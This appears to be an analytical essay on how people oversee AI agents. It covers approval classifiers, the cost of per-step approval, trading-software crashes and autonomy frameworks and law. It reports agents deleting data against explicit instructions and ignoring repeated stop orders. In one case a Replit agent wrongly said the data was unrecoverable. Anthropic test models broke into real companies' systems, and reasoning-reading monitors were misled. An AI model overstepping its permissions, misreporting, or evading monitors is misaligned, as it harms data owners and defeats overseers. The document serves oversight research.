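The classifier blocked 937 commands and let 116 through. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, about one in twenty, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number blocked to 943. A second check adds much less protection if it misses the same cases as the first.

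However, these commands were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81 per cent of unsafe actions when requests left the scope or risk unclear. This was partly because agents made unsafe changes by editing project files, which the classifier didn't check. There is no matching figure for people on the same kind of request.

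Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

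All of these measurements except the one by Ji and colleagues come from Anthropic, which sells the product. But Anthropic published the misses as well as the successes, and acted on the results. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

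OpenAI made a similar change in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often when a separate agent reviewed its requests to leave the sandbox than it did in manual mode. In both products, most actions have moved from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the overseer approves an action first, to level 7 or above, where she can at best find out afterwards.

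Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, distrusts this kind of protection because an AI classifier may not give the same answer every time. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes his alternative, a sandbox in which the operating system blocks forbidden files and connections regardless of any model's output. The newsletter recommends using both. A sandbox can't check whether an email the agent is allowed to send is the right one, and a classifier can approve a command that a sandbox would have blocked. The newsletter also notes that researchers have found that leading models can break out of badly configured sandboxes.

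### What 400 approvals cost

An agent that takes 400 actions at five seconds each finishes in about 33 minutes if nothing interrupts it. If a person takes ten minutes to answer each request for approval, the total time depends almost entirely on the number of requests.

| What needs approval | Requests | Time spent waiting | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | 33 minutes |
| Only irreversible actions, at 0.8% | 3 | 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
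| One action in ten | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | About 7 hours |
| Every action | 400 | 66 hours 40 minutes | About 67 hours |

If an overseer has to approve every request, the job takes about 120 times as long. At eight hours a day, 67 hours is more than eight working days. If she needs a minute to read each request, she also spends six hours and 40 minutes reading for a job that takes the agent half an hour.

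She gets little protection in return if she behaves like the testers. Suppose that one of the 400 actions is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If she catches 17 per cent of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, her chance of catching this one is

(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) ÷ 400 = 6.5%

With three requests instead of 400, she would stay in the range where the testers caught about 17 per cent, and she might do better if each request were unusual. This assumes that a person or program can pick out the right three. The classifier's false alarms would add only one or two blocked actions to the task, and the agent usually finds another way after each.

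### Longer tasks

The number of actions is likely to grow, because agents can complete increasingly difficult tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on that curve is 50 per cent.

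In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little more than a threefold increase a year.

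A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that it works alone for 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would need about five and a half hours. If it took an action every five seconds, it would take nearly 3,900 actions. With a ten-minute wait for approval of each one, the job would last 27 days, running day and night.

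For the same reason, the horizons can't be compared directly with Anthropic's turn lengths. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic concluded from these figures that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Part of the gap exists only because METR measures human working time and Anthropic measures elapsed time. A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, which is a good reason to give it less freedom than the horizon might suggest.

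The length of the time horizon is less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that plausible errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

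Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Ordinary work is messier than a test with a clear goal and an automatic score, so it probably needs more supervision than the chart implies. Even if horizons at work are 40 times shorter, they would reach the current level of METR's in about 19 months if they grew as fast as METR's, at tenfold a year, but Naam argues that they have been growing more slowly.

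### A formality, or the last check

Resilient Cyber calls per-step approval "a formality that users power through". The evidence for this is strong when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. People approve nearly all of them, miss most of the dangerous ones and turn the prompts off when they can. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiment with the testers supports it.

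If approval is seen as the last check before a rare, serious error, the acceptance rate is the wrong thing to measure, because even a perfect reviewer would accept almost every action. The testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but without any other check, those 143 commands would have run. Careful reviewers presumably do better than that average. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

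The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different actions. The overseer learns nothing from a thirtieth request to run the tests, and answering it uses up attention she will need later. Whether the agent should delete a customer database depends on whether she meant that one, which she knows better than any classifier, and a ten-minute wait for her answer is minor compared with the possible harm.

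Deciding beforehand which actions belong in that group is harder. A command that is harmless in one project can destroy work in another. Whether an action needs approval also depends on what the user has already agreed to, which the classifier misjudged in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. An overseer who approves only selected actions depends on whoever selected them, as Lunokhod 1's crew depended on the engineers who had chosen the tilt limit. The experiment does not show how well people would do with only a few serious requests a day about systems they are responsible for. The testers did better early in a session, which suggests that people would catch more, but 17 per cent is a low starting point.

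## Machines that act faster than people can stop them, 2010 to 2026

If an overseer approves a dangerous action, or if nobody asks her, someone can still limit the damage by stopping the machine quickly. Lunokhod 2 was slow enough for this to work. At its top speed it covered about 4 metres in the crew's shortest loop time. The same arithmetic applies to faster machines, with harm in place of distance:

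harm before the stop = harm per second × loop time

Computers that trade shares had made the first factor enormous years before anyone used AI agents.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

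A fund manager had set a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then sold them on. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

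At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. In a statement on the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its claim. The pause was shorter than Lunokhod's shortest loop time and too short for anyone to work out the cause of the crash, but a trader who was already watching could cancel an order, and other firms' computers could do so much faster.

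The program that had been selling kept running after the pause. FOW reports that it continued to sell until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

A pause on one exchange can also move the problem to others. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges had no such rule. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made the crash worse. Traders could send their orders to exchanges still running at full speed, where there might be few buyers.

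### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the firm sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Some days earlier, a technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop when a counter showed that it had traded the number of shares a customer wanted. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders and made 4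 million trades from 212 customer orders.

The loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, someone would have had to stop the software within six seconds to keep the loss to $1 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

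Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent looking for the cause while the software stayed connected to the market. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and the old function started running there too.

The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, which had grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the trading in about a second, and one at $200 million in about 80 seconds.

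The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it, and for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, the people in charge had to weigh the consequences of disconnecting customers against a loss of unknown size.

### Three deletions by AI agents

The best-documented accidents with AI agents involve deleted data. Most of the evidence comes from the owners of the data and the companies involved. The press widely quoted the agents' apologies and confessions, but these are weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

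In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent could change the app's live database. Lemkin ordered it to make no further changes without his approval, but it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). A press article reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he found out when he returned to the project, too late to stop the deletion.

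The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had relied on the agent's report, he would have given up on data he could recover. Two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

**OpenClaw, February 2026.** Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software replaces an agent's record of its work with a shorter summary, and the summary left out her instruction.

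Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of her messages. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. It kept running commands to clear out old emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down all its processes. TechBriefly put the number of deleted emails at more than 200, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them.

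Yue noticed the problem, understood it and gave the right order, as Lunokhod 2's crew had done when their stop command failed. Her order reached the agent as another message, so it could work only if the agent obeyed it. She could shut down the processes without the agent's cooperation, but only if she was close enough to reach the computer.

**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login details and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume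 that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

Jer Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but 67 times as long as the deletion took. More than 30 hours later, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and calendars. Railway later recovered the database.

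Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he blames Railway for giving every token full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. People who deleted something on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but software, which could delete a database in seconds, used a separate interface that carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

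All three owners had given their agents written rules against unapproved or destructive actions, and the agents broke them. These cases became public because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such rules work. They do show that an owner should not rely on written rules alone where a mistake could do serious harm. The speed at which agents can do damage is also still rising. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

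### Intrusions that people noticed months later

Lemkin, Yue and Crane all discovered the damage themselves. When Anthropic's models entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, people took months to notice. A September assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents and seven test runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

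Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and identified the incidents on 24 July. The earliest of these dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The first search missed the fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

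An automatic system caught part of one incident much sooner. A model called Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package in a public code library, and the library's security systems removed it in less than an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it.

#### What the models made of the evidence

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence in isolation to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1 per cent of cases. It treated real websites as elaborate fakes, and when real security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

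An unreleased research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later, it recognised a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

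In July, Anthropic said the incidents looked more like operational failures than failures of the models. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. Separate copies of the same model read the same evidence differently when they did not have the task's history, which supports this conclusion. Anthropic is more cautious about what the models "really" believed, because their answers changed with the wording of the question. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

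Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the latest thing it had read. This fell to 55 per cent after one further turn of its own work and to 40 per cent after three turns. An overseer who sends a warning and then stops watching may therefore get much less protection than the agent's first response suggests.

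#### Why reviewing the records was not enough

Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million records, far more than people could read. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Such a search can find an intrusion only after it is too late to prevent it.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. One Anthropic monitor would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning referred to a simulation and the monitor concluded that nothing was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that does not read the agent's explanations. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches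 the internet. They reliably caught these incidents when Anthropic ran them on the records, but Anthropic had designed them with such incidents in mind.

### Remedies that do not depend on a fast person

Some safeguards work however slowly a person responds, and others only give her more time.

| Safeguard | What a person has to do during the incident | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Nothing | Time to set up, and tasks the agent cannot finish |
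| Spending or rate limit | Nothing | Slows or blocks large jobs that are legitimate |
| Automatic pause | Act before the pause ends, unless the machine stays stopped | Interrupts good work, and activity may move elsewhere |
| Delayed deletion | Notice and cancel before the delay ends | Storage, and data that stays after its owner wants it gone |
| Backup | Restore the data afterwards | Storage, practice, and any work since the last copy |
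| Stop outside the agent | Notice the problem and reach the stop in time | Work left half finished |

Restricting permissions is the surest protection against a single disastrous action. The PocketOS agent's deletion took one command, so a limit on commands per minute would not have stopped it. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion without interfering with the task. But somebody has to choose the narrow permission beforehand, and people tend to take whichever option gets the job done.

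A limit on spending or speed suits harm that builds up. Its designer can work backwards from the loop time:

highest safe rate = acceptable loss ÷ loop time

If Yue could accept losing 30 emails and might need ten minutes to reach her computer, the agent could delete up to three emails a minute. Clearing 10,000 old emails would then take about 56 hours, a long time for a job she wanted done quickly. She could allow a faster rate if she could undo the deletions.

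A delay before a deletion becomes final gives an overseer a chance to cancel it, but the delay has to be longer than the overseer's loop time. Railway's 48 hours would have been more than enough for Crane, who noticed at once. But a deletion on a Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, too soon for a company where nobody looks until Monday.

Backups allow more time, but they do not cover everything, and they cannot recall an email or reverse a share trade. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply said the cases differed because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole storage volume, while this customer had deleted data inside a database. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise restoring their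 data, since they cannot know that an untested backup works.

The owner of an AI agent needs a way to stop it that works even if the agent ignores her commands. She can cut off its access to her accounts or end its program from another device. European law will require a way to interrupt high-risk AI systems. The owner also needs to know when to stop the agent. Knight's managers could have agreed in advance to disconnect their software whenever it sent out far more orders than it received, and to look for the cause afterwards. They would have lost some business to false alarms. After any stop, someone has to check the half-finished work before restarting the agent.

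The agent needs a way to stop as well. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because it could not finish the task. The abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside company's system. The run ended when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

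## Proposed levels and legal rules for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

PocketOS's founder never meant to let a coding agent delete his live database, but a token in an unrelated file made it possible. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed ways to decide deliberately how much an agent may do alone. Some proposals grade agents on a scale of autonomy, while others list what a person must be able to check or stop.

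### Five roles for the user

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, sets out several competing scales. One, from Morris and colleagues in 2023, ranks the AI's role. At level 2 the AI is a "consultant" that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, ranks the user's role instead, with the user as the consultant at level 3.

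Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. They treat it as a choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with access to a whole computer may have to ask before each action. In their example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and the model, tools and request stay the same at every level.

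| User's role | How the work gets done | If the user is slow to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages and completes code | The work goes at her pace |
| 2. Collaborator | They edit a plan and divide the tasks. She can take over the agent's part at any time | The agent continues with its own tasks until it needs her |
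| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks her which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable | The agent waits, or continues without knowing what she wants |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, keys and confirmation of important choices | The agent waits at a few points, or finds a way round them |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything. She can read its logs and switch it off | The work continues, and so do any mistakes |

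The last column is an inference, because the framework gives no response times. The need for a quick user probably doesn't fall steadily from level 1 to level 5. Communication is most frequent at level 2, so a slow user probably causes the most trouble there and at level 3. If she reads the agent's messages once a day, a level 3 agent that asks about its plan, then its reading, then its sources needs three days just for the answers. The level 4 agent in the example lets her list in advance what needs approval, and if she doesn't supply a key for an analysis tool, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool, so her slowness may only make the report weaker.

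A user who responds slowly has the least protection at level 5, which also requires the least involvement from her. Her only control is an emergency switch that shuts off all the agent's activity, and she has to notice a problem in the logs and use the switch before the harm is done.

Level 5 in this framework means that the user approves nothing, unlike level 5 on the ten-level scale of 1978, where a person approves a single proposed action. The "approver" at level 4 deals only with obstacles and important actions, so a user who approves every step doesn't fit that level either. An agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy in this framework, however capable it is.

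Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "rubber stamping", or approving requests without reading them, as an open problem at level 4. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, might exploit this to get approval for risky actions. They also ask how an agent can know which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions. A user's involvement might make the result worse if the material is too complex for her to follow. Developers might also be justified in running a level 5 agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. This second exception depends on the environment actually being closed. Anthropic believed its test environments were closed, but its models broke into outside companies' systems from them.

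### Certificates of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or put it in a new environment, the certificate would need renewing, because either change could alter when the agent involves its user.

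For the tests, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is too low, a standby user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then offers advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure could wrongly give a low autonomy level to an agent that never stops to ask, simply because it often fails when it works alone and needs a lot of help to pass. Nothing in its design would make it wait for anyone, so a certifier would need to test separately whether the agent stops and asks. The certificate would also describe only the agent, so a level 4 certificate couldn't guarantee that the company using the agent has somebody available to answer it.

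Other frameworks have adopted the five levels without the certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers argue that agents at the top of the scale should not be built. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and considered how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as an agent takes more control from its user.

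More autonomy can help or harm some values. A more autonomous agent may save its user more time, for example, but its errors may also take longer to find and fix. For safety, privacy and security, "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" concludes that the risk grows with each level of autonomy. Actions that are harmless individually can combine to do harm. As long as developers write all the code an agent can run, they can block particular actions, such as contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can cause a breach they didn't foresee.

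Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human judgement before an irreversible action, but those people had independent evidence to compare. A user who sees only an agent's own description of its proposed action has much less evidence.

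A strong reply is that keeping a person in control can add little safety and much delay. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A user who hands her approvals to a better checker gives up control but lowers the risk, which is an exception to the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that ceding more control creates more risk. Approving everything also takes more time than most organisations have. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance on agents, calls continuous human oversight of all of an agent's work "impractical at scale".

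This reply is a strong argument against per-step approval, but Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for that. They prefer "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control, and they call for clear boundaries, reliable ways to override an agent and better methods of checking that it stays within its limits. An agent that makes 400 unapproved edits inside a secure sandbox could meet those conditions. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether limits set in advance count as control. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" implies that they do, but the paper's table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes an agent that works within its limits from one that can remove them.

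Their evidence is also limited because they identify kinds of risk without measuring how fast each one grows, and they found "no clear benefit" from full autonomy in early 2025, when agents could do much less. Their case is strongest where an agent could remove its own limits, since people couldn't rely on being able to respond afterward.

### What European law requires

The European Commission says the rules for AI systems in the European Union's AI Act also apply to agents. The Act doesn't prohibit autonomous agents or assign them levels. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine among the areas with such systems.

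Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system must have a human overseer, and having one doesn't take it out of the category. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that tidies an inbox or fixes a website probably wouldn't. These duties therefore probably wouldn't have covered the three deletions described earlier.

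Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
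- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. These measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that sends rejections by itself would need stronger oversight than one that only suggests a shortlist. The overseer's abilities must also be "appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't require the same arrangement everywhere. It also doesn't require approval of each action. The only fixed check is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control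 and asylum.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act, how long a system should wait for her, or what should happen if she never answers. Suppose a hiring agent emails 200 rejections an hour and its overseer checks the results after eight hours. She has a stop button and can reverse any decision, but 1,600 people may already have read that they didn't get the job. One could reasonably argue that this isn't effective oversight, because the delay is part of the "context of use", but nobody yet knows whether regulators or courts will adopt that reading.

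The requirement for a "safe state" is more helpful to a slow overseer because it obliges the provider to consider what the system leaves behind when it stops. For example, an agent moving a company's records may have to finish or undo the current transfer before it halts.

How an inspector tests oversight will also matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, the inspector could confirm that the hiring agent has a stop button and that its overseer has read a warning about relying on it too much. In an experiment, the inspector could plant bad decisions and record how many the overseer catches, and how many emails go out before she does.

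*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It also warns that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, may lead agents to evade oversight. It advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* page explains.

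### Guidance on when an agent should ask

Singapore has gone further into the practical details, though as guidance and not as law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval at "significant checkpoints":

- decisions with high stakes, such as changes to sensitive data
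- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain price

The requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the overseer may have to write down a reason. IMDA also recommends tracking how often overseers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. A very quick answer may mean nobody read the request. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as the high acceptance rates discussed earlier, so an organisation would still need to test its overseers with requests it knows to be bad.

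Under the revised framework, the system should deny an action by default if human supervisors are unreachable, or if the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers. IMDA's January version had the same checkpoints but not this rule. An organisation still has to decide in advance what an agent may do in an emergency, such as shut down an overheating server.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also issued joint guidance, announced on 1 May by CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Under the guidance, designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. An agent shouldn't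 be able to carry out a high-impact action without approval, and a request to delete logs should be held until a person has reviewed it.

According to the guidance, agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It says that an agent should, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. This works only if the agent or a separate monitor recognises the uncertainty. The fixed list of high-impact actions protects against cases in which neither does.

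| | Who decides when a person checks | What triggers a check | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, level 4 | The developer, and the user before the task starts | An obstacle or an important action | No general rule. In the example, the agent avoids a tool if it has no key |
| Article 14 | The provider, with measures for the organisation that uses the system | No general trigger. Biometric matches need two people | Not stated |
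| IMDA | The organisation that uses the agent, and sometimes the user | High stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour | The system denies the action |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Designers or operators | High impact, costly errors, uncertainty | No separate rule, but high-impact actions can't go ahead without approval |

None of the four sets a limit in minutes or hours. A single limit would make little sense, since someone overseeing share trading may have seconds to respond and someone overseeing a research report may have days. But an organisation could set its own limit for each checkpoint and test whether its staff meet it. Recording response times, as IMDA advises, would supply the data, although IMDA suggests it mainly for spotting answers that come too fast.

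### What companies have adopted

AI companies' safety policies have paid more attention to what an agent can do alone than to how it should involve its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that the 2024 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treated the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a sign of higher risk. They object that this can exaggerate the difference between two agents, because an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a single click of approval to do the same pose similar risks.

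Product settings deal more directly with users who are slow to respond. Claude Code now leaves most approvals to a classifier by default. An IMDA case study describes a different compromise in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can last permanently for a project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks the user for approval again.

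CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a command will back up a database without changing it. This should help users who answer quickly make a better-informed decision. But users who can't read the command have to trust the explanation, and the case study gives no figures on how often users catch dangerous commands.

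## Where the comparison between rover and AI agent holds and fails

A company that gives an AI agent a long job has to decide how often a person should check the work. The frameworks and laws proposed since 2023 list situations that call for a check, but none gives the number of steps an agent should take between checks. A short calculation can provide that number for mistakes that people can repair.

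### How many steps between reviews

Suppose a person reviews the agent's work every n steps, where n is the check interval. Each review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and the agent's idle time. Each step goes wrong with probability p. After an error, each further step before the next review adds h to the cost of repair, because the agent builds on its mistake.

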